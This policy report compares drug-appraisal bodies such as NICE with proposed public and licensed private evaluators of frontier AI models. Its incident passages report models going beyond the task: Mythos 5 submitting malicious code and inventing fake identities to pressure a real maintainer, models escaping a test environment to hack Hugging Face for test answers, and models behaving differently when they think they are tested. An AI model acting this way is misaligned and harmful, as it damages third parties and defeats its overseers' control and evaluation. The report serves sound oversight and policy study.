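# Designing independent AI evaluation bodies: lessons from health technology assessment agencies

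## What health technology assessment agencies and AI evaluators do

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic review of a treatment's benefits, harms and often costs, to inform decisions on whether to use or pay for it. A medicines regulator decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to go on sale, while an HTA agency assesses how much better the drug is than what patients already get and, in many countries, whether the improvement justifies the price. Seixas, Regier and colleagues (2021), in *Describing practices of priority setting and resource allocation*, asked academics and officials in rich countries how their public health systems decide what to fund. Respondents named HTA more often than any other formal method. Elsewhere, funding still largely followed historical patterns and ad hoc choices. Only 58 of 450 invitees replied, and most were academics, so this is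 a rough picture.

AI evaluators test AI systems, and often review their developers' practices, to find out what the systems can do, how they tend to behave and whether their safeguards work. The field is much younger than health technology assessment and has few settled rules. The comparison with medicines applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

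### Why the maker should not be the only judge

The maker of a product usually knows more about it than anyone else, and also gains the most from a favourable assessment. A drug company chooses what to compare its drug with, how long to follow patients, and which statistical model to use to estimate results after the trial ends. It can make all these choices honestly and still get a result that makes the drug look better than it is. A hospital or ministry sees the result but has little ability to redo the analysis.

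Making companies publish more helps only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for AI safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Independent evaluation also starts from a worse position in AI than in medicine. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers largely control the subject of an evaluation, the choice of tester, the payment, the release of results and even their interpretation.

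An outside judge can be captured, meaning steered away from its public purpose by those it judges, by politicians or by any other interest. It also needs technical competence, meaning it must understand the product well enough to find the weak step in the maker's case. Guarding against capture conflicts with building competence, because the people who know the most often work for the industry, used to work for it or hope to. A body that turns all of them away may be independent but still miss weaknesses. Hiring them freely will make it more competent, but it then has to worry about whether its staff are loyal to the industry.

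HTA agencies have mostly accepted this tension and managed it. In *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment*, Oortwijn, Husereau and colleagues (2022) note that an industry representative is a stakeholder with something to gain and may also be an expert in trial design, and they ask agencies to define such people's roles clearly. Australia's drug committee even gives the industry a seat. Its industry representative also sits on the boards of three biotechnology companies, according to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme's *Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) Membership*.

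### One medicine's route through NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England must fund. Its appraisal of trastuzumab deruxtecan, which AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo sell as Enhertu, illustrates most of its process. The appraisal covered advanced HER2-low breast cancer, in which the tumour cells carry a small amount of HER2, a protein that promotes growth. Doctors had previously classed these tumours as HER2-negative, and no drug was licensed specifically for them.

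The company submits its evidence first. Under NICE's *Developing the guidance*, it has 56 days in a standard appraisal to provide this evidence and a working economic model with fully accessible code. Its medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data relevant to the question, and the company must let regulators pass their copies of the data to NICE. A company can decline to take part, but then it gets no recommendation. For example, NICE could make no recommendation on a related use of Enhertu because it had received no evidence submission.

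For HER2-low cancer, the main evidence was DESTINY-Breast04, a randomised trial in 557 people that compared Enhertu with whichever of several chemotherapies the patient's doctor preferred. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, Enhertu roughly halved the rate of disease progression or death, and cut the rate of death alone by about 40%. The argument was about how much benefit the NHS would get for its money, as nobody at NICE disputed that the drug worked.

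#### The QALY and the threshold

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer or better life. The figure that matters for a decision is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

Suppose a new drug gives patients two years of life at a quality of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The current treatment gives them one year at 0.6. The new drug yields 1.4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and the current treatment yields 0.6, so the gain is 0.8. If the new drug costs £24,000 more, each extra QALY costs £30,000.

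NICE can give more weight to QALYs in severe disease, multiplying them by 1.2 or 1.7 depending on how much future health patients lose under current care. Enhertu qualified for the 1.2 weight. In the invented example, that weight would raise the QALY gain to 0.96 and lower the cost per QALY to £25,000.

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022) bases it on opportunity cost. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of care for other patients, who lose some health. Ideally the threshold would equal the cost per QALY of the care that the drug displaces. NICE says it lacks the information to calculate this exactly, so it uses a range. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 when the committee considered Enhertu, and has been £25,000 to £35,000 since a government decision took effect in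 April 2026.

The committee does not automatically accept or reject a drug at either end of the range. As a drug's cost per QALY rises through the range, the committee has to give explicit reasons for accepting it, such as solid evidence, benefits that the QALY misses or an effect on health inequalities. The threshold also offers some protection against lobbying, because the committee has to weigh every plea for an exception against the loss to patients who are not represented. The review article *The NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* concludes by urging caution towards "special pleaders" and rejecting uncertain evidence as an excuse for approving a drug above the threshold.

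#### The check and the committee

NICE passes the company's submission to an external assessment group, an academic team commissioned to check the evidence. The group reviewing Enhertu questioned the trial evidence because the patients were younger than NHS patients with the disease, and some people in the comparison arm had received drugs in a way the NHS does not use. The company had also assumed that patients who had taken Enhertu would keep a better quality of life for 12 months after their cancer began to grow again, but the group thought six months was easier to defend.

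HTA distinguishes assessment, the technical review of evidence, from appraisal, in which a committee usually judges what should follow from that evidence. NICE's appraisal committees are independent advisory bodies, and NICE's *The appraisal of the evidence and structured decision-making* lists people from the NHS, universities, the drug and device industries and the general public among their members. The committee questions the company, the assessment group, doctors and patients, normally in public. The company's representatives then leave, and the committee meets in private to discuss confidential prices and agree a recommendation. NICE staff may stay but take no part in the decision.

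If the committee is leaning towards refusal, NICE publishes draft guidance and gives the company, patient groups and others 28 days to comment. The consultation on Enhertu changed the analysis considerably. The company accepted the six-month figure and switched to a smaller group of trial patients that better matched NHS practice. The assessment group adopted the same patients for its analysis.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about how to estimate long-term survival. The trial could follow patients for only a few years, but the economic model ran for 30, so it needed an estimate of how many would still be alive in the later years. The company fitted a standard statistical curve, the log-logistic, to both arms of the trial. That curve implied that Enhertu would go on protecting patients for more than ten years, although almost all of them had stopped taking it and seen their cancer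 progress long before. The assessment group found this implausible and used a gamma curve for the Enhertu arm instead. The gamma curve implied that after three and a half years, patients on Enhertu would die faster than those on chemotherapy, so the group capped the Enhertu death rate to keep it from rising above the chemotherapy rate.

The clinical experts could not say which curve was right because they see so few patients alive at ten years, and they were uneasy about using different curves for the two arms. The committee acknowledged that the group's method had limitations but preferred it because its five-year survival estimate looked more realistic.

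The committee used its own judgment rather than simply following its academic advisers. It accepted that the trial's patients were similar enough to those who would get Enhertu on the NHS. It judged the company's figures for quality of life after the cancer progresses to be high, but within the range accepted in earlier appraisals. The NHS's clinical lead for cancer drugs also corrected the cost of giving the treatment, which helped the company.

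The company's estimate was just under £30,000 per QALY. The assessment group's estimate was substantially above £30,000, as was the estimate based on the committee's preferred assumptions. The exact figures are secret because they would reveal the confidential discounts on the drugs. All the estimates relied on the same trial but differed in their assumptions about what happens after the trial data end. It takes a competent outsider to notice how much an estimate depends on a reasonable-looking curve.

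#### The outcome

The committee was willing to accept around £30,000, the top of the range, because Enhertu was innovative and patients had few alternatives, but the estimates were still too high. NICE's final guidance, *Trastuzumab deruxtecan for treating HER2-low metastatic or unresectable breast cancer after chemotherapy* (2024), published on 29 July 2024, did not recommend Enhertu. NICE estimated that about 1,000 people would otherwise have been eligible, and offered a rapid review if the companies cut their price.

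NICE reversed its decision in final draft guidance in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) links the change to the higher threshold and to a new method of scoring quality of life, which tends to favour drugs that lengthen life. The NHS began funding the drug at once from a special cancer budget, with routine funding to follow within 90 days.

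Regulations oblige NHS bodies to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months. Companies accept the process because of this obligation, which also gives them a strong reason to bargain. If the committee turns a drug down at its first meeting, the company may get one chance to offer a bigger discount before NICE releases the draft. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, but this doesn't by itself show that it is lenient towards the industry, because some of those medicines were presumably approved only after the company lowered its price to get under the threshold.

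### Three other ways to divide the work

In Germany, scientists assess a new medicine, and a separate committee decides whether it adds anything to existing treatment, and how much. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) examines the company's dossier and advises the Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and the statutory health insurers have votes. The committee's decision informs a price negotiation between the company and the insurers. There is no fixed price per QALY, and patients can normally get the medicine during the assessment.

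In Australia, no new medicine can join the national subsidy scheme without a positive recommendation from the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), whose members the government appoints. The government then makes the final decision on whether to subsidise a recommended medicine. The committee compares a medicine's effectiveness, safety and value for money with those of other treatments, much as NICE does.

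The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private non-profit organisation in the United States, has no legal power. It publishes assessments of new drugs, holds public meetings at which independent panels vote on the evidence, and suggests fair prices. Insurers may use its reports in negotiations or ignore them. Any influence it has comes from people finding its work credible.

| Body | Who assesses | Who decides | Who pays for the assessment |
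|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (England) | An external academic group, working from the company's submission | NICE's committee; the NHS must fund what it recommends | Government, plus charges to companies |
| IQWiG (Germany) | IQWiG, working from the company's dossier | The Federal Joint Committee | Statutory health insurance, through a levy |
| PBAC (Australia) | The health department and its outside evaluators, then PBAC | Government, but only after a yes from PBAC | Government, plus fees from companies |
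| Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (US) | The institute and academic modellers | Each insurer for itself | Mainly charitable foundations |

### What an evaluation of a frontier model involves

No standard procedure for AI matches NICE's, but evaluations of frontier models tend to include some mix of four activities.

AI evaluators are best known for testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or carrying out long projects without supervision. They ask the model expert-level questions, give it hacking exercises on isolated systems, or compare how well novices do a task with and without its help. Because almost any model will look safe if tested half-heartedly, evaluators also have to draw out its best performance by giving it tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes by using a version without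 the usual refusals.

Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do, rather than what it could do if asked. A tester might set up a situation in which lying or evading a monitor would help the model finish its task, then watch what it does. The results are hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Evaluators testing safeguards assume that the model has some dangerous ability and attack the defences around it, such as its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen questions and answers. A sufficiently determined attacker will often get through, so the useful finding is how much time and skill the attack took.

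Finally, evaluators may review a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A developer might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen because the model failed a set of biology tests. The reviewer would ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether the testers tried to get the model to answer well, and whether the developer has changed the model since the tests. This is the closest equivalent in AI to an external assessment group checking a company's survival curve.

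Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them to a top level where auditors could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible.

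Findings about AI systems also become outdated quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a specific version of a system in a specific use, and that evaluators should reassess the system when the developer updates it.

In HTA terms, AI evaluators so far do much more assessment than appraisal. They can report that a model completed a certain share of hacking tasks, or that its filters held out for a certain number of hours. But there is no agreed unit like the QALY for combining such results, and no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. The developer often makes the final judgement, under a safety policy it wrote itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks call for intervention and that private evaluators only apply the criteria.

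### Who evaluates now, and three designs for the future

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Governments have also set up technical bodies, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Specialist research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with developers. METR is known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. Large commercial firms are starting to do evaluations too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

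They think all this depends on the goodwill of a small number of companies. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe one-off contracts that are rarely public and let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Both groups have an interest in the matter, since several of their members work for organisations that evaluate AI or want more evaluation. Their description is still believable, given the contrast with NICE, where a company that withholds its evidence forfeits its recommendation.

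Proposals for sturdier evaluation arrangements fall into three designs. The first is an arm's-length public agency, which government funds but whose individual findings ministers may not dictate. NICE is the obvious model. The second is a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set requirements. Several US states have begun to write this idea into law. The third uses embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to allow this in September 2026.

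The designs differ in who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, and how far politicians control its appointments, budget and standards. They also differ in how the evaluator finds experts and keeps them free of conflicts of interest, what access it has to confidential evidence, what it has the right to publish, and whether companies can appeal against its findings. Some evaluators would be far more exposed than others to pressure from users and campaigners, like the pressure patient groups put on NICE over Enhertu.

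## The case for a public agency at arm's length from ministers

Drug companies give NICE their trial data because they want its recommendation. An AI developer can usually start selling a model without anyone's recommendation, so it has less reason to show outsiders its unflattering results. Supporters of a public evaluator therefore want the law to require developers to hand over evidence and give the agency access to their models.

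A public agency also doesn't have to compete for clients. When a company picks its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the company may pick someone else next time. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Public vs Private Bodies* and add that governments can give their own staff security clearances. Evaluators need clearances because testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires some idea of what real attackers know and what they still lack, and much of that information is secret. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that state-backed evaluators can build such information into their tests.

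A public body would also have a duty to share its findings with the public. Private organisations that learn the most about a danger don't always share what they know, and Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change as an example. An agency that tested every developer's models could use what it learned from one to design better tests for the next.

Finally, the agency's findings could be binding. Some proposals are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers should have to prove their models safe at approval gates. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more cautious about the analogy but attributed much of the FDA's leverage to its power to keep products off the market.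 That power goes further than any NICE has, since a company can still sell a drug that NICE has turned down.

Even some developers accept the principle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

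### What governments do in other dangerous industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The systems cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they asked who develops the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

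To explain such differences, the researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on several features. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Governments tended to do more of the work themselves where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market.

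The ratings are rough. For example, the researchers judged how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by the length of its international technical standards. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across all the features, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86 depending on the assumptions, which is too wide a range to determine how far governments should be involved. Someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous will get a high score and conclude that the government should do the testing. However, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, which alarmed the US government in 2026, make the low scores harder to defend.

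Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for the most serious risks when this requires secret information or deep access to a model. Private firms under public oversight could review a company's governance, do most security audits and run standard benchmarks. Their comparison of industries supports this only weakly, because it records who inspects each industry and doesn't measure how well the inspections work.

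Direct testing requires many staff. The researchers count about 1,200 FDA staff working on medical devices, and technical specialists make up more than 70% of the agency's audit teams. Scaling the FDA's device staffing to the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024, would give an AI agency 100 to 200 staff. Using the aviation regulator's staffing instead would give it 600 to 900. The researchers acknowledge that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many models need testing, and the 2024 figure is now well out of date. Still, their estimate of hundreds of staff is a useful benchmark for existing bodies.

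### Three public bodies, none of them at arm's length

AISI is the best funded of the national institutes described here and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it has no statutory basis. It is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could redirect or close it without new legislation. Developers let it test their models under voluntary partnerships, and AISI says the British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it.

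This has worked better than one might expect. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar role in the US Department of Commerce, with much less money. The Star reports that it will receive about $10 million this year, while the British government has backed AISI with £360 million. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks. If each employee cost $200,000, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI also relies on developers' consent to test their models.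 Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

The EU's AI Office has far stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission acts through the Office to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and access to source code, and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules, so there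 is little record to judge. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on promoting AI or coordinating policy.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the Commission, which enforces the AI Act |
| Money | £360 million in government backing | About $10 million in 2026 | The Commission's budget |
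| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Response to a bad result | Tell the developer and government, or publish | Tell the developer and government | The Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| Who can overrule it | Ministers | The commerce secretary and the president | The Commission's leadership, with review by EU courts |

None of the three is as separate from politicians as NICE. AISI and CAISI also lack one of the main advantages that supporters claim for a public agency. They don't have to win clients, but they still need developers to keep granting them access voluntarily, which gives them some reason to avoid offending those developers.

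### The US order and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 the US government took on a larger role in testing without creating an agency for it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role.

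The order also rules out reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats this as a rejection of the "FDA for AI" idea, but adds that a workable mandatory system would need just this kind of government test for dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service noted that, under the voluntary version, major developers might decline to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

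Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than the order, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it concluded that it could not comply otherwise. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but without a published finding from the government, outsiders could not check either side's case.

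Anthropic announced 18 days later that the government had relaxed the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had been working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). He was describing a negotiation, and it is hard to tell from his account what test the model had failed or later passed.

OpenAI meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The center often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the scheme as involuntary licensing in practice.

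The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal to AISI because it depends on American companies for most of the models it needs to test.

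Opponents of a public agency see these events as a warning. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Supporters would reply that the Commerce Department acted without the procedures they are asking for, such as NICE's published methods and draft decisions. In its statement, Anthropic likewise called for a statutory process with clear rules, based on technical facts.

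NICE's 28-day consultation would be too slow for a model that is already on sale and seems dangerous. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. This seems a sensible compromise, but it leaves export controls in place. The Commerce Department used those controls, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes as a strained fit for the purpose. A new agency would give developers little protection if ministers could still use export controls when they disliked its findings.

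### Pay, speed and secrecy

Even a well-protected agency might not be good at the job. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Governments pay far less than frontier developers, and public bodies can be slow to hire or to buy computing power. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies use resources less flexibly than private firms, and suggest that agencies keep a pool of accredited outside experts for surges in work.

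Their case studies also offer a more hopeful answer. In aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, which gradually allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. On that view, an AI agency would be most useful early on, while nobody is sure how to do the tests, but this is also when experienced staff would be hardest to recruit.

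Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because the agency's use of classified knowledge is an advantage but also prevents it from publishing everything. A detailed report on how a model helps with weapons could help an attacker. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would make those systems a target. An AI agency could publish its thresholds, the kinds of test it ran and its conclusion but keep the test questions secret, much as NICE publishes its reasoning but withholds confidential prices. The American framework is much less open, since even its rules are unpublished.

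### When the evaluator causes the problem

An evaluator can also cause harm itself. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. It had left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full abilities. In 10 of the 122 test runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

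In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team then noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

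In its *Incident Report*, AISI is fairly frank about its own part in this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Some tasks contained mistakes that led the model to treat them as impossible to complete within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

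Its researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is being tested.

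A private firm could easily have made the same mistake, since AISI reports that many evaluators used similar settings. It might also have had more reason to keep quiet, for fear of losing clients. But the mistake was dangerous because of the deep access that supporters want a public agency to have, including the right to test models without their safeguards. An agency with stronger powers would need someone to inspect its work. AISI investigated itself first and then asked METR for an independent review. It was still settling the scope of that review with METR when it published its report, so it had a say in what its inspectors would examine.

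## The case for licensed private evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, would solve the problem of government pay differently, by having private firms employ the experts and government supervise the firms. In what she calls regulatory markets, government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. It then licenses competing private evaluators to hold developers to those outcomes. Each developer must pay for this oversight, and an evaluator that is too lax can lose its licence.

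Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has proposed a version of licensed private evaluation that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the current bills but explains the reasoning behind them. Supporters think that legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. Private evaluators are closer to it, and they have to compete, so one that devises a faster or more revealing test could win business with it.

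Events in July 2026 gave supporters another argument. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records and discovered that its models had hacked three other companies some months before. Nobody had noticed these break-ins, which happened because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a good point, although Freedman runs Fathom, so he and Hadfield are promoting their own proposal.

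They also argue that a legal requirement would turn evaluation into a field of its own and draw expertise out of the AI companies. In their view, METR, Apollo Research, security firms and the big accountancy firms already have much of the necessary talent but lack a system that requires and rewards their work. Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small. A legal requirement would bring in money quickly, but training people takes longer, and in the meantime licensed firms would recruit from the same pool as AISI and the developers.

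### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Whether a licensed evaluator would have found the break-ins by Anthropic's models depends on what it could examine. Tests of the finished models might have shown that they could hack a company, but someone had to read the company's records to learn that they had done so.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this kind of access. An audit, as they use the term, draws on non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards, including its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor does this for each of these risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

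The evidence could include a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would also see how the company divides up its computing power, which might reveal a large undisclosed training run. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

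Because findings go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

#### The four AI Assurance Levels

The less an auditor has to take on trust, the more they can conclude. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer says its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

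An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the system they examined. They might find that the safeguards withstood several weeks of attacks, assuming the company supplied the same version it sells. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. They could also report whether staff use a version without safeguards, and whether managers followed their own safety policy before release.

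An AAL-3 auditor would make even fewer assumptions and would examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, such as hiding a second, more dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also call for research and pilot audits to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible.

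A company could lie to NICE too, but it would be taking a large risk, because NICE can check its trial data against the copies that medicines regulators hold. An AI auditor usually has no second source to check against.

#### Who audits the auditors

People who rely on an audit can rarely tell whether the auditor did it well. Auditing could turn into box-ticking or fall behind the technology without the reports looking much different. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved their accounts.

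The AI version would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could punish bad work by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want it to have a government's legitimacy but update its standards as quickly as a private organisation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of how good the auditors are.

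### What legislators have passed and proposed

No American state has yet adopted the whole scheme. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will designate auditors, but using them is voluntary.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must be evaluated, and how often | Who designates evaluators | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody; voluntary | Government Operations Agency | No control by the company assessed; fees may not depend on results |
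| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors of compliance with state law must register | Government Operations Agency keeps the register | No auditing one's own work; no interests likely to impair objectivity |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted 2026; pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Nobody; voluntary | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five organisations | Must be an independent third party with a policy on conflicts of interest |
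| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No designated authority | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | Commerce Department | A federal licence; developers would typically choose and pay their evaluators |
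| "Great American" AI draft (federal) | Discussion draft of June 2026, since succeeded by the FRONTIER AI Act | Developers of frontier models, every six months | CAISI | A CAISI licence; immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |

The Illinois law is the first in the country to require outside audits of large AI developers. They must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the cut-off at $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce the penalties, which Capitol News Illinois reports can reach $3 million per violation. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest.

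No Illinois authority decides who qualifies as an auditor, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent and independent. The state can object later, but it may not find out about a weak auditor until something has gone wrong.

California's SB 813 has more detailed rules for the auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to set up procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation, and to consider conflicts of interest, misleading applications and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. IVOs can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates. Developers don't have to hire an IVO to operate in California.

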